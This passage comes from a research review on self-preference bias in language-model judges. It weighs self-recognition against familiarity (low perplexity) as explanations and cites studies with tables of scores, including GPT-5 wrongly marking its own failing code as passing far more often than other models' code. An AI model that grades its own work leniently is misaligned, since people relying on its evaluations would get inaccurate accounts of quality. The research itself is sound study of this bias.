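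The table could also mean that fine-tuning teaches a model to pick one kind of summary whatever the question. After fine-tuning, the recognition and preference scores are almost identical in every row, even where the training had nothing to do with authorship. A model that had learned to pick the longer summary, and did so for both questions, would produce the scores in the fourth row. This is plausible because each prompt shows an article and two summaries and asks for "1" or "2". In the same way, a model trained to pick its own summary may keep picking it when asked which summary is better. The straight line would then show only that the model gives both questions the same answer.

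The models without fine-tuning avoid this problem. For each pair of summaries, the researchers compared GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written its own summary with its confidence that the summary was the better one. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) was 0.41 on XSUM and 0.37 on CNN/DailyMail. This is more direct evidence of a link between the two, although a summary that looks better could score highly on both. Mahbub and Feng later examined the correlation on wrong answers, where good quality cannot justify the preference.

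### Reverse causation and swapped labels

The correlation would not be a sign of favouritism if the models recognised their summaries because those summaries were better. Panickssery and colleagues therefore checked whether fine-tuning had improved the models' writing. Judges compared summaries from the fine-tuned models with summaries from the original versions, and gave the new ones an average preference of 0.46, slightly below even. Better writing therefore does not explain why preference rose along with recognition. The test does not rule out that a model, when asked which summary it wrote, names the one it considers better, so that its preference determines its answer about authorship.

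The last control left the summaries unchanged and added an author's name after each one. The names were correct in half of the trials and swapped in the other half. The scores below show the judge's preference for the summary it had actually written.

| Collection and labels | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-3.5 as judge | Llama 2 7B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, correct labels | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
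| XSUM, swapped labels | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| CNN/DailyMail, correct labels | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| CNN/DailyMail, swapped labels | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, swapping the author labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the label can change a verdict even when the text stays the same. The swap had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or on Llama 2. GPT-4's self-preference was strongest on CNN/DailyMail, where it kept choosing its own highlights even when they were labelled as another author's, so something in the text influenced its choice more than the label did.

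A label gives the judge information about authorship that it would otherwise have to infer, so the experiment cannot show that judges infer authorship in ordinary comparisons, where answers are unlabelled. GPT-4 might also favour a summary labelled "GPT-4" because it associates that name with good writing. Later label experiments had mixed results. Naming the models slightly reduced self-preference in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, whereas *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels bias judges.

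Panickssery and colleagues write that the correlation alone does not prove their hypothesis, and that proof would need tools for inspecting a model's internal workings that did not yet exist. Their hypothesis is that models with a better general ability to recognise their own text have stronger self-preference. Their controls leave open whether a judge prefers a particular summary because it recognised that summary. They also point out that some rival explanations are hard to separate from recognition. For example, if a model recognises its own text by its wordiness, wordiness is both a possible confounder and the means of recognition.

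### Two studies that found no consistent recognition

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) adapted the security questions that companies use to verify a customer's identity. Each of ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, wrote questions meant to distinguish its own answers from other models' answers. One question asked for the first three words that "ocean" brings to mind. All ten models answered the questions without being told their purpose, and the researchers discarded answers that named a model or company. Each model then had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five, in more than 45,000 trials.

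When asked which of two answers it had written, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's only 30% of the time. In general, strong models claimed their own answers and weak models claimed those of stronger ones. The order resembled public rankings of ability, except for GPT-4. The pattern remained when models were asked which answer they preferred. Because they had no independent measure of quality, Davidson and colleagues only conjecture that models pick the answer they consider best, whoever wrote it.

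If they are right, models do what the test for reverse causation could not rule out. This could also explain part of the earlier result, since human raters rated GPT-4's summaries best and GPT-4 was the best at recognising its own. But GPT-4 found it no easier to tell its summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, although the raters liked Llama 2's least. A model that simply chose the better summary should have found the comparison with Llama 2 easier.

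Some models in the security-question test also had habits that helped identify their answers. Llama 3 70B often complimented the user first, and Claude 3 Opus often began with a mild refusal, much as GPT-4 did before listing blue items. Among answers of up to 100 words, Claude 3 Opus identified its own 82% of the time when they had an introductory remark and 62% of the time when they had neither a remark nor a refusal. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 80% and 67%. Both models therefore stayed above chance without these openings, but both were also strong enough that they could have done so by choosing the better answer.

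*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 texts of about 500 words. All ten then read every text and answered two questions: whether they had written it, and which of the ten models had.

Each model had written only a tenth of the texts, so a model that always denied authorship would be right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. When they had to name the author, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as the 10% expected from random guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of their guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of those texts. Telling the models in advance which ten candidates to consider made little difference to either result. Some models associated good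 writing with a few leading companies in their written reasoning.

A model can favour its own text without being able to identify it, as Panickssery and colleagues had already pointed out. Bai and colleagues wrongly assume that a model must be able to recognise its own text before it can prefer it, and infer from this that recognition is unlikely to be the main reason for self-preference.

### Why the tests disagree

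The scoring method explains part of the conflict. When asked whether it had written a single summary, GPT-4 almost always answered "no", while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 usually answered "yes", regardless of who had written it. Panickssery and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the model's "yes" probability for its own summary by the sum of its "yes" probabilities for that summary and another author's. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 4% for its own text and 1% for another author's therefore gets a recognition score of 80%, even though it would answer "no" both times.

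Bai and colleagues scored the models' yes-or-no answers, so a model's readiness to claim authorship affects the result as much as its ability to recognise its text. A model that said "yes" to 60% of its own texts and 30% of everyone else's would be detecting some difference. But with nine texts by others for every one of its own, it would be right only 69% of the time, while always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time. Accuracy below 90% is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot recognise its text. GPT-5's written reasoning suggests that caution played a part, since it leaned towards "no" when authorship was uncertain. The researchers add that companies may have trained their models to avoid such claims.

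A model asked to choose a text's author from a list of names could detect that the text resembles its own and still fail because it cannot identify its own name. Nine of the ten models could always identify their own family, but a model's training data usually predates its release. GPT-5 rejected the option "gpt-5" on the grounds that no such model existed yet.

A model asked which of two texts it wrote needs no name and cannot deny authorship every time, but it can succeed by using any difference between the texts, including quality, and it must answer even when it has no idea. On CNN/DailyMail, Llama 2 changed its answer about authorship in practically every pair when the order changed, so its score of 0.5 reflects position alone. Pairs may also make recognition matter more in grading. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found much stronger self-preference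 in pairwise comparison than when judges checked or graded one answer at a time, and suggests that a judge can identify its own answer more easily next to a rival's. The difference could also arise because a forced choice turns even a slight preference for any other reason into a win.

Recognition also depends on the task. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the earlier positive result may be due to its short, structured summaries, smaller set of models and different model versions. Panickssery and colleagues themselves cite a 2023 test on ten-sentence fables in which GPT-3.5 recognised its own text better than GPT-4, which scored below 50%. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises another test, in which some models recognised their own text at rates clearly above chance and others did not.

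### The cues that Llama 3 8B used

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, studied what one small chat model relies on when it recognises its own text. The model wrote summaries and similar short texts for three datasets and continued passages by human authors for a fourth. At first, it distinguished its own text from human text in all four datasets, and from other models' text in all but the continuations.

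Much of this success came from length, since Llama 3 8B usually wrote more than the other authors. When the researchers cut all texts to the same length, the model lost most or all of its ability to distinguish its own text from that of other chat models, but it could still distinguish its own from human writing. For single texts, its accuracy against human authors ranged from 52% to 66%, and on one of the four collections it was no better than chance.

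The model did not seem to use perplexity to recognise its own text. In the continuation task, its text had lower perplexity than the human original in 99% of pairs, but the size of the difference had almost no relation to its answers. Across all the comparisons, the correlation never exceeded 0.16 and was usually much lower. The base model, which has had no post-training, could not reliably recognise its text. The researchers conclude that the chat model learned during post-training what its own writing is like.

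They then looked for signs of this self-recognition in the long lists of numbers that the model uses to represent text. They computed a vector by taking the average difference between the numbers for texts the model had correctly labelled as its own and the numbers for texts it had correctly labelled as not its own. When they added this vector during processing, the model labelled almost any text as its own, and when they subtracted it, the model labelled almost no text as its own. Removing the vector cut the rate at which the model labelled texts as its own from about 50% to under 30%. In the paired test, adding the vector to the words of one text made the model more likely to pick that text.

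These interventions show that the vector affects claims of authorship, but the experiments did not test whether it affects grades. The vector may also represent something broader than "my own text". Cheerful, conversational passages activated it most, and unpleasant or highly technical ones activated it least. That difference separates chat assistants from human writers, but would be of little help in telling one assistant from another. A judge with this ability could recognise its own answer and favour it over a human's for that reason, but most studies of self-preference compare the judge's answer with another model's.

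The choice of opponent therefore affects what a recognition test can show. The recognition task in *AwarenessBench* (2026) pairs a model's continuation with the human original, so a good score would not show that the model can tell its own answer from another chatbot's.

### Tests on current models

In September 2026, *Strangers to Themselves* still described self-recognition as contested. Newer results show that the strongest models can identify the company behind a text very reliably. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Five models then had to name the author of each text without a list of candidates.

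Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The figure was 97.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 97.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, but only 58.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol, so not all leading models can do this reliably. Naming the exact model was much harder. Of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, Fable 5.2 identified the model for one and Opus 5.5 for none, so these Claude models can tell that a text comes from Claude but not which version wrote it.

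This helps to explain the earlier failures. Fable 5.2's accuracy over all 34 writers is 10.7% when scored by exact model, as Bai and colleagues scored their ten models. But a judge would only need to recognise the model family to favour its own text, and it would then favour related models too.

When the models explained their answers, they cited wording as well as content. They associated Claude with dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around dashes, GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and stock phrases. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. Desai and colleagues connect this with reports that some companies train their models on Claude's output. A Claude judge that favours text it believes Claude wrote should therefore favour Kimi K3's text too, but so would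 a judge that simply likes the style.

These results weaken the objection that judges cannot recognise their own text, at least for some current models, but Desai and colleagues did not ask the models to grade anything.

A model might also respond differently to its own text without being able to name the author. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token as it reads. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model was less uncertain while reading its own answers than while reading any other model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no difference. The effect was close to zero in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, the effect also appeared when the text was in the user's message,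 where a judge normally reads the answers.

Asking a model whether it wrote something may therefore miss a reaction to its own text that could still influence its grades. G. and Lindsey found that chat models can also report when someone else has inserted words into their side of a conversation, but this ability relies on a different internal mechanism. They trace part of the drop in uncertainty to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. Implicit recognition, as they call it, thus depends partly on how predictable the text is, so it is hard to separate from the familiarity account.

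## Whether judges simply favour text they find predictable

Two papers in early 2024 outlined the familiarity account, which attributes self-preference to low perplexity rather than to recognition. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) conjectured at the end of *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* that high likelihood might explain self-preference. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, treated self-preference as one case of a wider "familiarity bias". Later that year, Wataoka and colleagues were the first to state the account in full, and they tested it on judges' own answers.

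### GPT-4's score against human votes

Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with two models' answers and the user's vote. Eight of the models that wrote the answers also acted as judges: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and six small open models from 2023.

Their measure of bias comes from research on fair classification, where "equal opportunity" means that a classifier accepts deserving cases at the same rate in every group. A bank's model, for example, should approve the same share of reliable borrowers among women as among men. Here the deserving case is the answer that the human voted for, and the two groups are the judge's own answers and other models' answers:

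bias = P(judge picks its own answer | human picked it) − P(judge picks the rival answer | human picked it)

A score of 0 means no bias, and a negative score means the judge underrates itself. GPT-4 agreed with humans in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer (0.945), but in only 118 of the 278 pairs where they preferred the rival answer (0.425). The difference, 0.520, is GPT-4's score, the highest of the eight judges. Two open models, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, also showed clear self-preference. The other judges scored close to zero, three of them slightly below it.

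### Why a strong model scores as biased

The same verdicts that give GPT-4 an equal-opportunity score of 0.520, which suggests a huge bias, give a small bias by the measure of Chen, Wang and colleagues. They subtract the gold win rate from the win rate the judge gives itself. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs (89.9%) and humans chose it in 1,960 (87.6%), so the bias is 2.3 percentage points. The equal-opportunity score is so much larger because humans seldom preferred the rival's answer, and GPT-4 chose its own in 160 of those few pairs, more than half.

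A judge can also get a high score by making sensible guesses. Suppose a judge can tell which answer is better in half of the pairs, and in the other half picks the answer that looks more thorough, which is always GPT-4's. The judge then agrees with all 1,960 votes for GPT-4 and with 139 of the 278 votes for a rival. Its score is 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50, almost the same as GPT-4's score, although it would treat a thorough answer from any other model in the same way. It agrees with the human vote in 94% of pairs. If it picked at random in the unclear cases instead, its score would drop to zero, but it would agree with humans only 75% of the time.

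Careless human votes have a similar effect. If GPT-4's answer is truly better in 950 of 1,000 pairs and humans pick the wrong answer 8% of the time, they will vote for the rival in 122 pairs, even though GPT-4's answer is better in 76 of them. A perfect judge would agree with only 46 of those 122 votes and get a bias score of 0.62.

GPT-4 may still have favoured itself in some of the 160 pairs, as it perhaps did with the blue items. But any good judge whose own answers usually win should get a high score, so the score is weak evidence of how strong GPT-4's self-preference was.

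### Comparing answers at similar perplexity

To test their explanation, Wataoka and colleagues calculated each judge's perplexity for both answers in a pair, given the user's question, and subtracted one from the other. They sorted the pairs into bins by this difference and counted how often the judge and humans each picked the first answer in each bin. Most judges picked the more predictable answer more often. Four judges (Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and a 12-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model) showed this tendency more strongly than humans did.

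Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included one of the judge's own answers from those that did not. If authorship itself mattered, a judge's own answer should win more often than another model's answer with the same advantage in perplexity. For the same four judges, the two win rates were similar in every bin. They conclude that perplexity is the essence of the bias. If so, self-preference would be what *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) calls "a special case of familiarity".

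This is the best direct evidence for the account, but it excludes GPT-4, the judge with the highest score, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to compute their perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues saw that GPT-4 fits their explanation poorly. They suggest that high perplexity marks subjects that were rare in a judge's training data and that the judge may not understand, yet GPT-4 had broader knowledge than the other judges and the strongest bias. They therefore used GPT-4's policies to explain cases like the blue items.

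Of the four judges that fit the pattern, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B clearly favoured themselves. Vicuna-7B scored close to zero and the OpenAssistant model slightly below it. Both found their own answers more predictable than other models' answers and favoured predictable answers more than humans did, so on the familiarity account they should have favoured themselves. The equal-opportunity score may be unfair to weak models, for the same reason that it exaggerates the bias of strong ones: sensible guesses go against a model whose answers usually lose. Even so, a preference for predictable text and a preference for the judge's own text clearly occur together in only two judges.

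Wataoka and colleagues added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models as judges to cover more capable systems. Their judgements also followed perplexity more closely than humans' did. This shows that the models prefer predictable text, but the Chatbot Arena data had no human votes on the models' own answers, so the result doesn't show a self-preference that predictability could explain.

### Does low perplexity go with quality?

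A judge that prefers predictable text may simply be preferring better text, since garbled sentences and odd word choices both raise perplexity and lower quality. The human votes in each bin are meant to control for this. Stureborg and colleagues made a similar comparison using experts instead of ordinary users. They had GPT-4 rate summaries of 100 news articles, 16 per article, that experts had already rated from 1 to 5. They then calculated the average perplexity of the summaries at each rating, using an earlier OpenAI model because GPT-4's probabilities were unavailable.

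The summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, and those it rated 5 had an average of 5.34. For the experts' ratings, the average fell only from 6.80 to 6.36. Experts therefore share some of GPT-4's preference for predictable summaries. The rest may be bias, although the two declines are not strictly comparable. A strict rater gives top marks to fewer summaries, so those summaries will be more extreme in any feature that goes with quality, and GPT-4 was stricter than the experts on at least one criterion, factual consistency.

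GPT-4 gave higher ratings to summaries of more predictable (lower-perplexity) articles, while the experts' ratings showed no such relation. If predictable articles had simply led to better summaries, the experts should have rated those summaries higher too.

Ohi and colleagues measured the bias more directly by putting human and judge scores on the same scale and subtracting the human score from the judge's score for each text. They calculated the rank correlation between this difference and the text's log-probability. A positive correlation means the judge overrates likely text and underrates unlikely text, relative to humans. They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B as judges on two tasks, turning structured facts into English sentences and correcting grammar. The correlations were 0.38 and 0.43 for GPT-3.5, and 0.17 and 0.21 for Llama 2.

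In the first task, the bias was strongest when the judges rated relevance, meaning whether the sentence was based on the given facts, and weaker when they rated fluency. This makes sense if likelihood is a fair sign of fluency but a poor sign of whether a sentence matches its source. Length could also contribute, because Ohi and colleagues used the log-probability of the whole text without dividing it by the number of tokens, so longer sentences count as less likely even if every word is easy to predict.

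GPT-3.5's probabilities were unavailable, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's for both judges. These probabilities predicted GPT-3.5's errors better than they predicted Llama 2's. That fits poorly with the familiarity account of self-preference, in which a judge favours text that is predictable to that judge itself. If judges merely favour text that is predictable to any language model, they will prefer language models' output to human writing in general. They will prefer their own output to another model's only if it is more predictable by this common standard.

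### Correcting for likelihood

Ohi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They searched the training data for the texts with the most biased scores, which were likely texts that the judge had overrated and unlikely texts that it had underrated. They put eight of these into the judge's prompt as examples, along with their human scores. The uncorrected judge had received eight random examples with human scores.

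| Judge and task | Correlation of overrating with likelihood: before / after | Agreement with human scores: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, facts to text | 0.38 / 0.32 | 0.48 / 0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B, facts to text | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.40 / 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | 0.43 / 0.37 | 0.45 / 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B, grammar | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.48 / 0.52 |

All the figures moved in the right direction, though only GPT-3.5's gain in agreement on the first task was significant at the 5% level. If likelihood was misleading the judges, correcting for it should improve their agreement with humans, and it did. But the examples may also have helped in other ways. When GPT-3.5 rated fluency in the first task, its bias rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.29, while its agreement with humans rose from 0.41 to 0.55. A judge probably learns something about how humans score in general from examples on which it has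 made large errors.

One case from Ohi and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate likelihood from quality. A system given the fact that MotorSport Vision is in the city of Fawkham wrote "The Motor sport of Vision is in Fawkham." Humans gave this 85 out of 100. Llama 2 gave it 2.46 out of 5 before the correction and 4.32 after it. The sentence was among the least likely in the test data for Llama 2, and Ohi and colleagues attribute the first score to likelihood bias. They suppose that humans took off marks for the space in "Motor sport". But the sentence also garbles the name, so Llama 2's lower, uncorrected score was arguably the fairer one.

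No judge rated its own text in these tests. The results support the familiarity account's first claim, that judges overrate predictable text, but they don't show whether this explains self-preference.

### Self-preference on yes-or-no criteria

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Pombal, Rei and Martins, examines self-preference and perplexity together in newer models. Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3 235B, each answered the same three sets of prompts and then judged all the answers against a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and each criterion is whether the code passes a particular test. HealthBench contains medical conversations with criteria written by people. It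 has no answer key, so the researchers treated the majority vote of five judges as correct.

Their measure starts from the criteria that an answer fails. The overestimation rate is the share of these that the judge wrongly marks as met. The researchers then compare the judge's rate for its own answers with its rate for unrelated models, leaving out other models from its own family:

ratio = overestimation rate for own answers ÷ average overestimation rate for unrelated models' answers

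A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, because a judge that is lenient towards everyone has a high rate both for its own answers and for unrelated models' answers. GPT-5's code failed 337 tests on LiveCodeBench, and GPT-5 wrongly marked 128 of them (38%) as passed. Its average rate for unrelated models' code was 1.9%, so its ratio was about 20. The ratio was 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B. On the other two sets, the ratios were much closer to 1, and GPT-5 again had the highest, at 1.5 on both.

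A ratio of 20 partly reflects how rarely GPT-5 overlooks other models' errors. It could also reflect difficulty, because a strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle and might fool any judge, while a weak model's are obvious. Pombal and colleagues confirmed that stronger models' failures were harder to judge. They then compared GPT-5's code with that of one other capable model at a time, keeping only the tests that both programs failed. This joint-failure check ensures that GPT-5's tests are not harder than the other model's.

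| GPT-5's code compared with | Ratio, all failed tests | Ratio, tests that both failed | Number of tests that both failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.5 | 7.1 | 221 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 209 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 19.1 | 12.3 | 247 |

The ratios stayed far above 1, although their margins of error are wide, with a 95% interval of 6.5 to 39 for Qwen 3 235B. On HealthBench, the ratios after the same check were between 1.3 and 1.5. Difficult tests therefore cannot account for GPT-5's leniency. However, two programs can still fail the same test for different reasons, such as when one crashes and the other misreads the problem in a plausible way. If GPT-5 approves its own misreading, the cause is that it reads the problem the same way when judging, not that it finds the wording familiar.

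### Splitting the results by perplexity and recognition

To test the familiarity account, Pombal and colleagues calculated each judge's perplexity for the answers of all twelve models and divided the answers into four equal groups, from most to least predictable. If familiarity explains self-preference, the ratio should fall to 1 when the judge's own answers and the others are equally predictable. They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer, and calculated separate ratios for the answers it recognised as its own and for those it did not.

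| Test set | Most predictable quarter (95% interval) | Own answers recognised | Own answers not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) | 1.16 | 1.09 |

Among the most predictable quarter of answers, a sizeable self-preference remained only on LiveCodeBench. It was slight on HealthBench and absent on IFEval, as the familiarity account predicts, but self-preference on IFEval was weak to begin with, so there was little to explain. The other three quarters are uninformative because few of the judges' own answers fell into them. On LiveCodeBench, for example, the interval for the third quarter runs from 0 to 44.

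The ratio of 1.48 counts against the strict claim that only perplexity matters, but answers within the most predictable quarter can still differ widely in perplexity. A judge's own answers make up one twelfth of the total, so they could all fall in the most predictable third of that quarter. The comparison would then still be between very predictable and fairly predictable answers, and familiarity could produce a ratio above 1. A stricter test would match each of the judge's answers with another model's answer of nearly the same perplexity.

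Splitting the LiveCodeBench results by recognition gives a clearer contrast. Judges were lenient towards their own code when they recognised it and severe when they did not, as the recognition hypothesis predicts. But the judges' own responses, rather than the researchers, determined which answers counted as recognised, and whatever led a judge to identify an answer as its own may also have made it overlook the faults. If judges identify competent-looking code as their own, as Davidson and colleagues' conjecture suggests, the recognised group will contain more code with well-hidden errors. Judges could likewise be more likely both to identify predictable code as their own and to approve it.

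The split between recognised and unrecognised answers may also partly reflect differences between judges. If a lenient judge says "yes, I wrote this" to almost everything and a fair judge almost always says "no", pooling their answers would put most of the leniency in the recognised group, even if recognition affected neither judge. A useful check would be to see how a judge treats other models' answers that it wrongly identifies as its own. If it is just as lenient with those, its leniency depends on how the text looks to it rather than on who wrote it.

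Across all twelve judges, the LiveCodeBench ratio also rose with length, from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers to 5.32 for the longest. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer answers are harder to evaluate. They did not hold length constant in the other two splits, so differences in length may contribute to both results.

The splits by perplexity and recognition cover only the nine judges with open weights, because these analyses need access to a model's probabilities or extra prompting. GPT-5, the most biased judge in this study, is therefore missing, as GPT-4 was from the earlier one. The familiarity account remains untested for judges with closed weights. It also cannot explain the effect of author labels, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* points out, because labels leave the text unchanged.

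### Preferences that perplexity does not capture

A judge may favour an answer for reasons other than predictability. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether perplexity explains why many judges prefer answers in English. They used a version of the MMLU test professionally translated into 14 languages. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges tended to choose the English answer whether or not it was correct.

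English is also the language these models know best, so English answers might win because they are more predictable. Zhou and colleagues show comparisons with Chinese for one judge, M-Prometheus-14B. The correlation between its preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. For the same difference in perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more strongly over a Chinese answer than over another English one.

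Zhou and colleagues then fitted two regressions, one that predicted the preference from perplexity alone and one that also included the language of the answer. Adding the language improved the prediction most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. They conclude that perplexity cannot fully explain the preference for English.

Perplexity is hard to compare across languages because models split some languages into many more tokens per word than others. A correct answer can also have high perplexity merely because the judge would have phrased it differently, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 merge each answer with the judge's own style of answering, then measured the perplexity of the words that carried the answer. They could not check the merged answers by hand, and they acknowledge that errors in them would make perplexity look less important,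 and language more important, than they are.

This step also limits what the result can show about self-preference, because the merging was designed to remove the part of perplexity that reflects a judge's own phrasing. The familiarity account is that a judge favours this phrasing. The experiment shows that a judge can prefer one kind of text over another at equal perplexity, so self-preference could plausibly have more than one cause too. But the experiment did not compare a judge's own answers with anyone else's.

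### Changing perplexity while keeping the meaning

All these studies compare texts that differ in more than perplexity. A better test would be to make one text more or less predictable without changing what it says, and see whether the score changes.

In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o compare human-written text in 30 languages with a version that had been machine-translated into another language and back. GPT-4o often preferred the machine version, especially in languages with little training data, and the versions it preferred tended to be the more predictable ones. But translating a text twice can damage its meaning, and the preferred versions were also closer to English in a model's internal representations, so the study does not show how much of the preference was due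 to predictability.

In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) controlled the meaning more closely. They studied search systems that use small language models to score how relevant a document is to a query. They had Llama 2 7B rewrite each document at several temperatures; temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. Higher temperatures gave less predictable rewrites, but human raters found little difference in their quality. In all three document collections, one system's average relevance scores fell as average perplexity rose, with correlations stronger than −0.8.

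Even small changes in meaning could affect the scores, so Wang and colleagues also used a statistical method called instrumental variables. They predicted each document's perplexity only from whether a human or a language model had written it, then tested whether the predicted perplexity was related to the relevance score. Since the human and machine versions had almost the same meaning, a difference in score should come from perplexity. The estimated effect was negative, meaning higher perplexity went with lower scores, and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of search system and collection. They describe the effect as relatively weak, though even a small advantage can change the order of search results.

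This is good evidence that perplexity can influence a model's score when the meaning stays almost the same, but the models tested were search systems that compare numerical representations of a query and a document, not judges that choose the better of two answers. The second method also can't be applied directly to self-preference, because it assumes that the source of a text affects its score only through perplexity. If a judge can recognise its own text, that recognition may also affect the score, and the familiarity and recognition accounts differ on whether it does.

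The temperature experiment would be easier to adapt. Researchers could have a third model write several versions of an answer with the same meaning, measure the judge's perplexity for each, and check whether the judge prefers the versions with lower perplexity. If the familiarity account is right, it will, and its own answer will lose its advantage over an equally predictable rival version.

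## Changing a few words of the judge's own answer

Panickssery and colleagues trained models to recognise their own summaries, and self-preference rose along with recognition. Mahbub and Feng instead tried to make a judge's answer harder for it to recognise by replacing two words with synonyms. The judge then favoured its answer less, but the effect was small.

### Reading questions with one right answer

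Mahbub and Feng used the 2,086 questions in the validation set of QuALITY, a reading comprehension test based on stories and magazine articles of about 4,200 words. Each question has four options, one of which human annotators have marked as correct. Each model read the passage, picked an option and wrote a short reason for its choice.

Feng (2025), in *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, shows two answers to a question about how the ship could navigate through the alien cosmos in "The Starbusters", a science-fiction story by Alfred Coppel. One answer is option A, that the crew could calculate the route, citing "Bayne's astrogation and the crew's efforts to plot a course". The other is option B, that the crew could sight alien stars, on the grounds that the text mentions it.

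The judge read the passage, the question and two answers, one of which it had written. The prompt asked which answer was correct and allowed only "1" or "2" as a reply, so the judge could not reason in writing first. The five judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each judged every pair in both orders, and Mahbub and Feng discarded the verdict if it changed with the order. They kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer, so they could check each verdict against the answer key.

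Mahbub and Feng concentrate on the harmful cases, in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the rival answer is right. Every vote for the judge's own answer in these cases is harmful self-preference, so the judge's accuracy is the share of its votes that go to the rival. DeepSeek-V3 was a more accurate judge than Llama-4-Scout overall, but less accurate than either Llama 4 model in the harmful cases. It judged its own answer better in 73% of its comparisons, but its answer was better in 66% according to the answer key. The two small models underrated their own answers. Mahbub and Feng conclude that harmful self-preference is a problem of the three larger judges.

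Roytburg and colleagues later retested three of the five judges with their Evaluator Quality Baseline, leaving out DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4-Maverick. Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30.0% and other models' wrong answers 36.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 33.5% and 41.1%. Only Llama-4-Scout favoured its own wrong answers over those of other models. So most of these three judges' apparent self-preference would have gone to any model's wrong answer.

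### Recognition and preference on wrong answers

In a separate prompt, Mahbub and Feng asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. Across 6,669 harmful cases, the correlation between claiming an answer and preferring it was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.65). If both of these yes-or-no outcomes were split evenly, this correlation would mean that the judge picked the same answer for both questions about 82% of the time.

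Good quality cannot explain this correlation, because the judge's answer is wrong in every case, but shared belief could. A judge that wrongly thinks the crew calculated the route may pick option A for both questions, even if recognition does not affect its preference.

The correlation also combines verdicts from different judges. Suppose one judge picks its own answer 80% of the time in both tests and another 20% of the time, with no link between the two tests for either judge. Their combined verdicts would still show a correlation of 0.36. Differences between judges could account for some of the 0.63, though they would have to be extreme to account for all of it.

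### The reasoning borrowed from DetectGPT

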